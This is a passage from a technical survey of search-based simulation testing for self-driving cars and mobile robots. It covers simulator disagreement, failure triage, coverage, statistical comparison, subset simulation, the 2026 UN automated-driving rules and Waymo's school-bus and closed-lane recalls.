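*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compares a small physical car with a detailed simulation of the same car. The tests covered ordinary driving, corrupted images and images designed to mislead the car's neural network. Only some results carried over to the physical car, even though the team had built the simulation to match it.

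Testers can check a failure without hardware by running the same test in a second simulator. Markus Borg and colleagues did this with a pedestrian-detection system in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), using two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Search found dangerous tests in both. But when they ran the same tests in each simulator, the safety violations differed, and so did the movements of the cars and pedestrians.

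Testers can use disagreement between simulators to filter out failures that may not be real. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes an approach called digital siblings, which runs a separate search in each of two simulators and maps the failures by features of the road. Where the maps agree, a failure is more likely to come from the driving system than from a quirk of one simulator. The paper's own method runs every test in several simulators during the search and favours tests that fail in all of them, so it spends less time on failures that only one simulator produces.

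Agreement between two simulators is limited evidence. If neither models glare, both will miss the failures it causes when the car drives toward a low sun. Keeping only the failures that appear in both simulators also discards real ones whose cause only one simulator reproduces, and the LeoRover results suggest that missed failures are already the larger problem.

*SimFusion* (2026) uses a fast, simple simulator alongside a slow, detailed one and lets the search choose between them. This works better when the two simulators differ consistently. If the simple simulator always overstates clearance by half a metre, a tester can subtract the error. If it overstates clearance only when vehicles turn, the search may miss dangerous turns.

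### Rendered and generated sensor data

Simulators such as CARLA draw their images with a game engine. Neural rendering produces more realistic images by reconstructing a real street from recordings. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that learns the colour and density at every point of a scene and can then draw the scene from a new position. Gaussian splatting does the same with many soft coloured blobs and is faster. Diffusion models generate images of scenes that nobody recorded.

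These methods can cause false failures in new ways. Rendering works best near the path of the recording vehicle, but a search for failures moves the car off that path, where the program has to infer what the camera would see. A generated pedestrian may change shape between frames, or appear in the camera image but not in the lidar data. Practitioners at Volvo Cars rated 12 questions about testing for Song and colleagues, and the question of how to validate simulators of all these kinds ranked third, at 4.2 out of 5.

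One of the main ways researchers measure realism is to compare a rendered image with a real photograph from the same position, either pixel by pixel or through the features that a trained network extracts (a measure called LPIPS). Another is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of many generated images with those of many real ones and so does not require matching photographs.

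Both can overlook the detail that matters. A distant pedestrian of 20 × 60 pixels covers 0.06% of a high-definition image, so an image without the pedestrian can score almost as well as one with it. The third way, which compares what the system does when given real and rendered versions of the same scene, is therefore the most relevant to testing. The comparison of UniAD's object detection on original and generated images, mentioned earlier, is an example. Carl Lindström and colleagues made such comparisons on a large scale in *Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2024) and found that LPIPS and FID were good indicators of how much a perception system's results would change.

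Even if simulated images match the recorded scenes, they may still be unrealistic once the car leaves the recorded path. Testers have no photographs from the new path to compare them with, so they have to check the images around the failure by eye or reproduce the scene on a test track.

### A checklist for each failure

1. **Watch the run.** Discard it if the encoding produced an invalid test or if the simulation broke the laws of physics, and report the bug. If the simulator only miscounted the collisions, correct the count and keep the failure.
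2. **Run the test again 14 times**, leaving out the original run. If the failure recurs, record how often. If it never does, its true rate is probably below 20%. Set a minor failure aside at this point, but keep running the test if the original run could have killed someone.
3. **Shorten the test or replay the faulty module**, so that engineers can reproduce the failure while they work on it.
4. **Check that the system could have avoided it**, using its braking and acceleration limits or a second driver. Start from the moment a careful driver would have noticed the danger. If no response would have worked, remove the test from the failure count.
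5. **Inspect the sensor data.** If the system misread a rendered or generated image, look for a real image of a similar scene and see whether it makes the same mistake.
6. **Run the test in a second simulator**, if one is available. Agreement makes the failure more urgent. Disagreement is a reason to find out what differs, and not enough to discard the failure.
7. **Try a sample on the physical machine**, where this is safe. Include tests that passed in simulation, because only they can reveal what the simulator misses.

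## Judging a test suite and what it proves

After engineers confirm the failures a search found, they still have to work out how many separate faults caused them and how much the search may have missed. They may also want to know how often the system would fail in use, but a search for failures can't measure that.

### Counting distinct failures

A search that finds one crash usually finds many more like it, because it keeps altering the tests that came closest to failure. A hundred crashes may therefore share one fault. In the SaFUZZ drone study, 77 failed runs represented eight faults and three false alarms.

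The simplest count treats two failures as distinct if their inputs differ by more than a threshold. Suppose a car crashes in six tests in which another car cuts in at 8, 9, 10, 11, 18 and 19 m. If any difference counts, there are six distinct failures. Grouping neighbouring values less than 2 m apart leaves two, and raising the threshold to 8 m leaves one. Testers should therefore choose the threshold before they see the results.

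Clustering extends this idea to many features. The tester describes each failure with a list of numbers and scales them so that metres don't outweigh seconds. An algorithm such as DBSCAN then groups failures that have enough close neighbours. It leaves isolated failures ungrouped, and these are worth checking because each may be the only sign of a separate fault.

Engineers can cluster failures by features of the test or of the system's behaviour, but both can mislead. A car that ignores stationary vehicles will hit them in town and on motorways, by day and by night, so clustering by test features may give four groups for one fault. Clustering by behaviour can put different faults in the same group. Two cars that brake late for a pedestrian look the same, even if one did not detect the pedestrian and the other misjudged the distance. In a modular system, engineers can separate these cases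 by finding the first module with a wrong output. For neural networks, Hazem Fahmy, Fabrizio Pastore and Lionel Briand presented HUDD in 2021, which groups the images a network got wrong by how much each neuron contributed to the result.

Repairing faults is the most reliable way to count them. Engineers fix one fault and rerun every failing test, several times each if the results vary. The failures that disappear probably shared that fault. This works poorly for end-to-end systems, because retraining changes the whole network and can remove unrelated failures or create new ones.

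A feature map counts the grid cells that contain a failure, so the total depends on cell size. The grid in the road contest had four features with ten intervals each, or 10,000 cells. With 20 intervals each, it would have 160,000 cells, and the same failures would probably fill more of them. A map is more useful if each cell also gives the number of tests run, because three failures in four tests is a much higher failure rate than three in 300, and a cell without failures may be untested.

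A decision tree can summarise failures as a rule, such as "the car is driving faster than 50 km/h and the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". Because the tree learns from tests that a search chose, the rule may reflect that choice of tests rather than the causes of failure. Testers can check the rule with new random tests. If 40 of 50 new tests that match the rule fail, the van matters if only five of 50 fail without it, but probably doesn't if 38 still fail.

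### Does coverage track faults?

Coverage is the share of items on a list that a test suite has exercised. The list might contain lines of code, requirements, neurons in a network, types of traffic situation, or combinations of conditions.

Full coverage can be easy to reach. The 32 two-valued driving attributes mentioned earlier have about 4.3 billion combinations but only 1,984 pairs of values, and eight well-chosen tests cover all the pairs. At half an hour per run, a tester could reach 100% pairwise coverage in four hours and still miss a crash that needs fog, a wet road and a pedestrian together.

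Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes studied 31,000 test suites for five Java programs in 2014. Suites with higher code coverage found more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, there was only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection.

The evidence for coverage is weaker still for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising it produced less natural images and exposed fewer defects. In 2023 Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that the diversity of the input images correlated more strongly with faults than neuron-based coverage did. They estimated the number of faults by clustering the network's errors, so their result depends on how well the clusters match actual faults.

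*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compares a coverage-guided test generator with a random one. The coverage-guided generator filled more than twice as much of the grid, but the two found nearly the same number of the faults planted in the car's software. That software was simple, and coverage may matter more for a mature system whose remaining faults occur only in unusual situations.

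Coverage is therefore more useful for finding gaps in testing than for showing that testing is complete. Engineers can use an empty cell, such as the one for junctions in heavy rain, to decide what to test next, but they can infer little about how many faults remain once every cell is filled.

### Comparing two search tools

A fair comparison gives both tools the same budget, including any simulations used to train a model or prepare seed tests. In the drone study by Shrinah and colleagues, the surrogate's large advantage over random testing shrank to a saving of about 6% once the training runs were counted. If a tool spends a long time choosing each test, the budget should be measured in hours rather than simulations.

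One of the tools compared should be random sampling, with the same encoding, validity rules, simulator settings and oracle as the others. The MORLOT experiments showed that a difference in collision sensors alone can make guided search look far better than it is.

Search algorithms also use random numbers, so a single run of each tool may only show which was luckier. Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand set out a standard procedure in 2011: repeat each search many times, compare the results with a rank test, and report an effect size. Suppose two tools find these numbers of distinct failures in five searches each:

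- Tool A: 3, 5, 6, 8, 9
- Tool B: 2, 4, 4, 5, 7

The usual effect size, Vargha and Delaney's Â₁₂, is the chance that a randomly chosen search with A beats a randomly chosen search with B, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Of the 25 possible pairs of searches here, A wins 18 and ties one, so Â₁₂ = 18.5 / 25 = 0.74.

The rank test, called the Mann–Whitney U test, estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Here that is about 25% of the time, so five searches are too few to establish that A is better. If the same pattern held over 20 searches each, the figure would fall to about 1%. The test uses only the order of the results, so one search that happens to find hundreds of failures can't decide the outcome, as it could if the averages were compared.

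In a comparison of two tools, the sample size is the number of searches, not the number of tests. A search that generates 500 tests counts as one observation, because each test depends on earlier ones. With three searches per tool, a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if every search with one tool beats every search with the other.

### Why a search result is not a failure rate

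Suppose 1% of cut-ins in real traffic happen at less than 12 m, and a car crashes in half of these and in none of the others. Its true failure rate is 0.5% of cut-ins. A search that spends 80% of its runs on close cut-ins will find crashes in 40% of its runs, which is 80 times the true rate.

In this example, the tester can correct the figure. Close cut-ins make up 1% of traffic but 80% of the tests, so each one should count as 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125 of a run, which reduces the figure from 40% to 40% × 0.0125 = 0.5%. This correction, called importance sampling, works only if the tester knows how likely the method was to choose each test. Testers normally can't calculate these probabilities for a genetic algorithm, because each generation depends on all the earlier ones.

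The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenes at random in the proportions in which they occur in traffic. If the runs are independent, the formula for rerunning a flaky test applies here too, with p as the failure rate. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with 3,000 passes at 95% confidence, set the chance of passing every run to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

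If there are no failures in 3,000 runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. If engineers then fix the fault, they need 3,000 new scenes without a failure to claim 0.1%, because they have adjusted the software to the old ones.

The limit applies only to one type of scene, as the simulator reproduces it. If a car meets a cut-in every 50 miles, a failure rate below 0.1% means only that it fails in a cut-in less than once per 50,000 miles. Showing that failures are much rarer takes far more runs.

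### Subset simulation

Subset simulation estimates very small failure rates by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in 2001 for engineering structures. To apply it to cut-ins, a tester needs a model of how often each kind of cut-in occurs and a score such as the smallest clearance:

| Level | Scenes sampled | Runs | Reached by 10% of runs |
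|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All cut-ins, as common as in traffic | 1,000 | Clearance below 6 m |
| 2 | Only those with clearance below 6 m | 1,000 | Clearance below 3 m |
| 3 | Only those with clearance below 3 m | 1,000 | Clearance below 1 m |
| 4 | Only those with clearance below 1 m | 1,000 | Collision |

After about 4,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is the product of the four shares, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. The algorithm sets the first three thresholds so that 10% of runs reach them. At the last level it counts collisions, so 250 collisions in 1,000 runs would give 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ instead. With a true rate of 10⁻⁴, 4,000 plain random runs would produce 0.4 failures on average, and none about two-thirds of the time.

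The difficult step is sampling only the dangerous scenes in realistic proportions. For level 2, the algorithm starts from the 100 scenes with less than 6 m of clearance and uses a Markov chain to create more. It alters a scene slightly and compares how common the old and new versions are in traffic. If the new one is a quarter as common, the algorithm simulates it only a quarter of the time. It keeps the new scene if the clearance is below 6 m, and otherwise counts the old scene again. A genetic algorithm would always favour the smallest clearance, however rare the scene.

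If all runs were independent, the estimate would have a typical error of about 19%, and plain sampling would need about 278,000 runs to match it. In practice, neighbouring scenes in a chain resemble each other. If each run after level 1 counts as a quarter of an independent one, the error rises to about 34%, and plain sampling would need about 85,000 runs to match it.

These figures depend on the traffic model being accurate about rare scenes, for which there is the least data. If the model makes very close cut-ins half as common as they really are, the estimate may be only half the true rate. Repeated runs of a scene also need to give the same score, or the algorithm has to treat the simulator's random variation as another input.

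The score must also fall gradually as scenes get closer to each important kind of failure. Suppose half of all crashes happen because the planner freezes in scenes where slightly different conditions would leave 20 m of clearance. Level 1 is unlikely to include one of these crashes, and the algorithm discards the safe scenes around them. The estimate then leaves out half of the crashes, and this error can't be detected from the results.

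### What practitioners would adopt

Song and colleagues included subset simulation among the methods they presented to practitioners in their review. Two of the four authors worked on the review from inside Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated them. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, were how an end-to-end design changes the way engineers test a car and how engineers could argue that such testing is complete. The team then selected 17 papers on end-to-end systems from 1,389 search results. Sixteen of them cover generating critical scenarios, and only one addresses completeness.

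A group of 21 practitioners discussed the papers in a workshop. The table gives some of their reactions.

| Method | Reaction |
|---|---|
| CCTest (hardest manageable scenes) | Highly valuable and in line with current work |
| Subset simulation of car-following | Similar techniques already in use, but hard to apply with many dimensions |
| EpiTESTER (search on the most influential features) | Highly useful for a growing collection of scenarios |
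| CoCoMagic (comparison of two versions) | Could support regression testing |
| Misleading patterns on a pedestrian's clothes | Highly relevant, because clothing colours have hidden pedestrians in practice |
| AutoFuzz (search for traffic violations) | Promising, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings that it can't freely alter |
| MORLOT (many-objective reinforcement learning) | Scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
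| STCLocker (deadlocks) | Less critical than collisions, so not a current priority |
| Noise added to individual pixels | Unclear whether a real camera would ever record it |

The practitioners generally preferred methods that learn from real traffic or limit the search to plausible scenes. They doubted that a few parameters could describe even a simple scene realistically, and they expected methods with many stages to be hard to fit into their existing tools. They also asked for a common framework for comparing methods. These are first impressions from one company, and the practitioners based them on presentations of the papers without trying the tools during the study.

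The paper on completeness presents SAFR-AV, a 2023 method by Sagar Pathrudkar and colleagues. It lists driving skills such as changing lanes, retrieves real examples of each, learns which parameter values occur together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered this highly relevant to their work. But the paper does not establish what level of coverage would be enough or how coverage relates to safety, and the practitioners could not say either.

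### What the 2026 UN rules require

Regulators have left much of that question open as well. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while a Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national rules. Both exclude driver assistance and cover systems that do the whole driving task, including those that may ask a person to take over.

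The global text passed with 12 members in favour, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstaining, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The binding text, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

The rules require manufacturers to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument about the system's safety supported by evidence, and to have an audited system for managing safety. At a meeting in March, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these requirements and on monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

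The general standard requires the system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, quoted this clause from the draft in February and objected that it gives no way to measure such a driver and that the draft set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Consumer Reports (2026), which wants stricter oversight than the industry does, likewise asked for objective criteria, and for independent review so that manufacturers don't approve their own safety cases.

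Manufacturers must combine simulation with track tests and real-world tests, and show that their simulations are credible. A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. These limitations affect search-based testing because a search is good at finding places where a simulator is wrong. If a simulator models wet roads poorly, both failures and passes on wet roads are doubtful evidence.

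UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment and that the vehicles must store safety-relevant data. Consumer Reports points out that crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. Records from deployed vehicles could also improve the traffic models that subset simulation needs.

Recordings of human driving may also help testers choose better scores. In October 2026 the European Commission presented an analysis of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a value of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832. These values have the same meaning as Â₁₂, so when a crash was paired with a normal drive, distance ranked the crash as more dangerous in about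 88% of pairs. Part of this result is unavoidable, because vehicles get close before they collide.

Search-generated tests are most useful as evidence when a safety case makes a specific claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims its car avoids a collision whenever another car cuts in at least 12 m ahead under stated conditions. A single confirmed failure within those conditions disproves the claim. A search that finds no failures supports the claim only to the extent that the search is good at finding them. The manufacturer can measure this by planting known faults in the software and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 15 of 20, it is likely to miss some real faults too.

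Engineers can also use search to show that they looked for foreseeable dangers, found some, and fixed them. Regulators will audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. A search can add difficult cases within each type of scenario, but it can't add types that its encoding leaves out. One annex to the draft describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so a tool that places only vehicles and people would leave a gap in coverage.

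Authorities can run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. According to a proposed explanation of the draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may be virtual if the toolchain can handle them, and may fall inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system was designed for. An assessor could use search to choose the tests, which would make them harder for a manufacturer to prepare for than a fixed list.

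Search results can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how often dangerous scenes occur. They also can't show by themselves that a car matches a careful human driver. A manufacturer could run a model of a careful human driver on the same tests, but a search against the car selects scenes that are hard for the car and may be easy for the human. A fair comparison would require scenes drawn from real traffic, or a separate search against each driver.

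Regulators may set separate requirements for end-to-end systems. In October 2026 Japan proposed that they first identify the problems these systems raise, then discuss whether the systems need specific rules, and finally draft amendments. Japan's concerns include the difficulty of reproducing a system's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident.

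## Navigation problems that testing has neglected

A search can't find a type of failure that its encoding leaves out, and most published drone and robot studies encode only stationary obstacles. Real robots also have to deal with people, stairs, wrong maps, other robots and police officers.

### How good is the evidence of neglect?

For their review of robot testing, Chur and colleagues narrowed 21,068 search results to 198 papers and added 49 found by hand. They matched the papers to concepts from international software-testing standards. Only seven papers dealt with integration tests, which check whether components work together. Four dealt with end-to-end tests, three with tests of single units, and five with activities such as planning a test and evaluating its results.

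The review counts papers by kind of testing, not by navigation problem, so it can't show how many teams have tested robots on stairs or in crowds. The selection of papers was also partly subjective. When pairs of reviewers screened the same 60 papers by title, they agreed on only half. The low counts are still informative, because the review team searched by hand for papers on the aspects that its first search had missed. These counts matter for navigation because many failures arise from interactions between components. For example, a planner that works well with a correct position may steer a robot into a wall when the position estimate is off by half a metre.

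Checking what test tools can change is a more direct way to find neglected problems. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, a test file sets the number, size, shape and position of static obstacles, the robot's route and some of its settings. The developers considered the smallest distance to an obstacle a good stand-in for the risk of collision, which is reasonable for boxes and walls. But none of the study's five layouts included stairs, people or vehicles, even though ANYmal has legs so that it can climb stairs and the study lists people and vehicles among the hazards that industrial robots face. The drone contests also used only fixed boxes as obstacles from 2024 to 2026.

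Fixed boxes are convenient for testing because a few numbers describe them, the distance to them gives a smooth score, and they don't react to the robot. The table roughly classifies the less convenient problems.

| Problem | State of testing |
|---|---|
| People and crowds | Well studied, but with no agreed pass mark |
| Stairs, ramps and irregular objects | Common in training, understudied in searches for failures |
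| Localisation errors | Well studied, but rarely linked to navigation failures |
| Map errors | Understudied |
| Long missions | Some field trials, few searches |
| Timeouts and over-caution | Often recorded, rarely the target of a search |
| Several robots | Well studied for identical robots, understudied for mixed fleets |
| Written traffic rules | Studied, but unsolved |
| Human instructions and temporary rules | Understudied |

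### People and crowds

When a test sends a robot and a simulated person towards each other in a narrow corridor, the result depends on how the person moves. If the person always steps aside, the robot passes without having to avoid anyone. If the person follows a fixed path, a search will soon find cases where the person walks into a robot that has already stopped. Neither result is good evidence of what would happen in a real corridor.

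Many simulators use versions of the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995. The model pulls each simulated person towards a goal and pushes them away from walls and other people. The strength of the push determines how readily people make room, so a tester can sometimes turn a failure into a pass by changing that one setting.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Passing 30 cm from someone is normal in a crowded lift but alarming in an empty hall. A robot can also fail by keeping too far away. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause showed in 2010 that a robot can freeze in a dense crowd if its planner ignores people's willingness to make room and so treats every path as blocked.

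Navigating through crowds is a weak example of a neglected problem. Robotics researchers have studied it for decades, and Wu and colleagues' vision-language tool already looks for scenes in which a robot gets too close to people. How to model human behaviour and what should count as a pass remain unsolved. A good test would give simulated people a range of reactions measured in real corridors, including those of people looking at their phones. Testers would rerun each failed test with a second model of how people walk and check whether the robot could have slowed down or stopped in time.

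### Stairs, ramps and irregular objects

Most encodings describe an obstacle by its outline on the floor, which works for a box but not for a table. A laser scanner that measures one horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor detects only the table's legs, so a tall robot may drive between them and hit the top. If the fitness function measures the distance to the legs, it may return 40 cm of clearance for a run that ended in a collision. The fitness function has to use the full shape of both the robot and the object.

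Distance to obstacles is not a useful measure on stairs, because a legged robot has to touch the steps. A tester could instead measure how close each foot lands to the edge of a step, or how close the body's tilt comes to the angle at which the robot would tip over.

Ramps are simpler to score. A robot standing on a slope with its wheels locked starts to slide when the friction coefficient is lower than the tangent of the slope's angle. At 15 degrees, it needs a coefficient of at least 0.27, so a floor with a coefficient of 0.35 leaves a margin of 0.08. Steepening the ramp to 18 degrees reduces the margin to about 0.03. The margin therefore shows the search which changes bring the robot closer to sliding. However, Chur and colleagues list friction and material deformation among the things that simulators model poorly, so testers need to check these failures on real ramps more often than they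 would check failures with boxes.

Generating difficult terrain automatically is common in training. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a walking controller for the ANYmal robot on simulated hills, steps and stairs, adjusting the terrain during training to keep it difficult but passable. A controller may do well on terrain from the generator used in its training but badly on other terrain, so testers should use a different generator. They should also test the planner and the walking controller together, because the planner can choose a staircase the robot can't handle or mistake the top of a staircase for flat floor.

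### Localisation and map errors

An error in a robot's estimate of its position also affects its estimate of how far it is from obstacles. If the robot estimates that it is 50 cm to the left of its true position, its log may record a safe distance from a wall it has just scraped. The fitness function therefore has to use the true position from the simulator.

A robot's position error can be a poor score for the search, because it often stays small and then jumps. In a corridor with identical doors every 5 m, a robot may track its position to within a few centimetres until it mistakes one door for the next. Many robots use a particle filter, which keeps many weighted guesses about the position. For these robots, a tester can use the total weight near the true position minus the total weight near the strongest wrong one as the score. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8. If moving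 a shelf changes them to 0.55 and 0.45, the score falls to 0.1, which makes that shelf position worth exploring further even though the robot's estimate is still correct.

To test how a robot handles map errors, the search should change the building but not the robot's map. A test could be a short list of edits, such as closing a door or moving a pallet 2 m. The search could then have two objectives, maximizing disruption to the robot's navigation and minimizing the number of edits, because a robot that gets lost after someone moves one pallet has a more serious fault than one that gets lost after a complete refit.

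Researchers have tested the effects of sensor noise more than those of wrong maps. The RoboVAST tests of indoor navigation included degraded sensors, and several drone tools interfere with GPS signals. Localisation is also one of the oldest research subjects in robotics, so the only neglected work is the search for small localisation or map errors that have large effects on navigation.

### Long missions

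The ANYmal tests used missions of 10 m, and the drone tests lasted a few minutes. In a mission that lasts a working day, an early event can cause a failure hours later. If a wheel slip throws off the robot's estimated heading by half a degree, the robot will be 87 cm off course after 100 m unless something corrects the error.

Chur and colleagues use the example of a restaurant robot that must recharge in time to keep its battery at 40% or more. Suppose a blocked aisle adds a detour that uses an extra 1% of charge per delivery. After 12 deliveries, the battery is at 39% instead of 51%. The lowest charge minus 40 gives a smooth score, because it falls a little further the earlier the search blocks the aisle. A score based only on collisions would not guide the search towards blocking the aisle.

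Long runs also use up the available simulation time. An eight-hour shift takes 48 minutes in a simulator that runs at ten times real speed, so 50 runs take 40 hours. A tester can save time by storing the simulation's state at a promising moment, such as when the battery is at 45% with three orders waiting, and trying many continuations from there. This works only if the test bench can also restore the memory of the robot's software, including its map and task list.

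Nick Hawes and colleagues reported in 2017 on field trials of long missions, in which their service robots ran for a combined 104 days in four deployments and travelled 116 km. Such trials can reveal failures that develop slowly, but nobody can rerun a day at a care home with one event changed. Search-based testing could do this in a simulator. Valle and colleagues, who shortened day-long lift tests, provide one of the few examples of similar work.

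### Robots that stop, and robots that block each other

A search for small clearances isn't designed to find robots that stop too early. If developers fix only the failures it finds, each fix may make the robot more cautious. In the ANYmal pilot, on the same tests, the newer algorithm made far fewer safety stops but timed out somewhat more often.

A better score for over-caution is the robot's travel time divided by a reference planner's time in the same layout. If the robot takes 60 seconds and the reference takes 40, the score is 1.5. If narrowing a gap by 10 cm raises the robot's time to 100 seconds but doesn't change the reference's, the score rises to 2.5. When the robot never arrives, the time limit caps the score, so the tester can add to it the distance left to the goal. The reference planner also filters out layouts with no way through. It should use the same safety margins as the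 robot, or the search will reward layouts where the robot rightly avoids gaps that are too tight.

When several robots work together, one stopped robot can hold up the rest. Warehouse planners often give each robot a timed route so that no two need the same spot at once. The plan works as long as every robot keeps to its schedule, so a tester can search for the smallest delay that breaks it. Suppose one robot leaves a crossing 3 seconds before the next arrives. If the first robot waits 2 seconds for a person, the gap falls to 1 second. Testing each group of robots separately would be slow, because twenty robots form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The search can instead use the smallest gap in the whole fleet as its score and look for delays that reduce it.

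Testing no longer neglects interactions between cars or between drones in a swarm. STCLocker searches for deadlocks between cars, and SwarmFuzz looks for cases where drones push each other into obstacles. In both studies, however, all the vehicles ran the same software. Neither study covers robots from different manufacturers that share a corridor, where each may wait for a signal that the other never sends.

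### School buses, closed lanes and police officers

A self-driving car can also fail without getting close to anything. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, with exceptions such as oncoming traffic on some divided roads. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi drove around a stopped bus. The car passed close to students getting off, then drove past the stop arm on the other side.

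According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In some cases the car stopped or slowed for a school bus, the software then classified the car as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The features were not new, but the fault appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 police citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had updated every affected car so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority.

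More incidents followed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 and another two days later. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the fix was adequate. One reason it gave was that most of the incidents identified in its investigation had happened after 17 November 2025.

The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo completed the fix, and nearly 12 months then passed before the query. Even if the fix cut the monthly number of incidents by 75%, about 60% of them would have come after it, because that period was about six times as long. NHTSA's summary gives neither the total number of incidents nor the miles driven, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Some of the later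 incidents may also have had a different cause, and the query is meant to establish whether they did.

Waymo issued two more recalls later in November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One followed eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. Waymo was still working on a fix and had taken its cars off freeways. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

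It was the second recall of the year over closed freeway lanes. The first, which Waymo reported in June, covered 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it did not recognise the construction zone. The software also gave too much priority to one goal in the school bus cases. Such priority problems are conflicts between features, like those that FITEST searched for in driver-assistance software.

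**Why distance gives no signal.** In all three runs below, a car comes up behind a stopped school bus and eventually passes it with 1.5 m to spare.

| Run | What the car does | Smallest distance to the bus | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops 1 m behind the bus and waits until the lights go off | 1.0 m | Yes |
| B | Stops 4 m behind the bus and waits until the lights go off | 1.5 m | Yes |
| C | Stops 4 m behind the bus and leaves while the lights are flashing | 1.5 m | No |

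A search that minimizes distance can't distinguish B from C, and it ranks A above both. It would therefore move towards cars that stop close to the bus, which is untidy but legal. Distance is even more misleading in a closed freeway lane. A car alone there may be further from other vehicles than it would be in traffic, so the search would score the violation as safe unless it placed workers or equipment in the lane.

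**A score based on the rule.** NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the original failure as a car that did not "stop and remain stopped". A tester could turn this into a score with three stages, in the way that Hauer and colleagues stack scores for motorway scenes. Lower scores are closer to a violation:

1. If the car reaches the bus after the lights have gone off, the score is 1,000 plus the number of seconds by which it was late.
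2. If the car stops and waits, the score is the planner's preference for waiting over driving on, scaled to run from 0 to 100.
3. If the car drives on while the lights are flashing, the score is minus the number of metres it travels before they go off.

The second stage is possible because many planners calculate a cost for each option and choose the cheapest. The gap between the two costs shows how close the car came to leaving, even if it never moved. A search might progress like this:

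| Test | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bus's lights go off early | Car arrives 12 seconds too late | 1,012 |
| Lights stay on for longer | Car waits, with a clear preference for waiting | 40 |
| A second bus queues behind the car | Car waits, but only just | 5 |
| The second bus moves closer | Car drives 18 m while the lights are flashing | −18 |

The test also has to account for stopping distance. A car driving at 11 m/s that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop. If the lights start flashing when the car is closer than that to the bus, the run should not count as a violation.

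An end-to-end network may not calculate separate costs for waiting and driving on, in which case the tester could measure how far the car creeps forward while it waits. Even this score has a flat region if the car stays still in one test and drives off in the next. Running the same bus tests on the old and new software would still show whether an update had changed the car's behaviour.

This doesn't show that a search would have found Waymo's faults. The tester would have had to include school buses, their lights and a reason for the car to move on, and the simulator would have had to reproduce the software's mistaken prediction. Waymo's report also doesn't specify which school-bus tests the August release had passed.

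**Instructions from people.** School-bus rules are written down, and LawBreaker already searches for violations of written traffic laws, but a police officer can suspend those rules with a gesture. In one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban, a Waymo tried to overtake a patrol car that was weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, points out that no ordinary traffic rule covers this situation, although most drivers would stay behind the police car.

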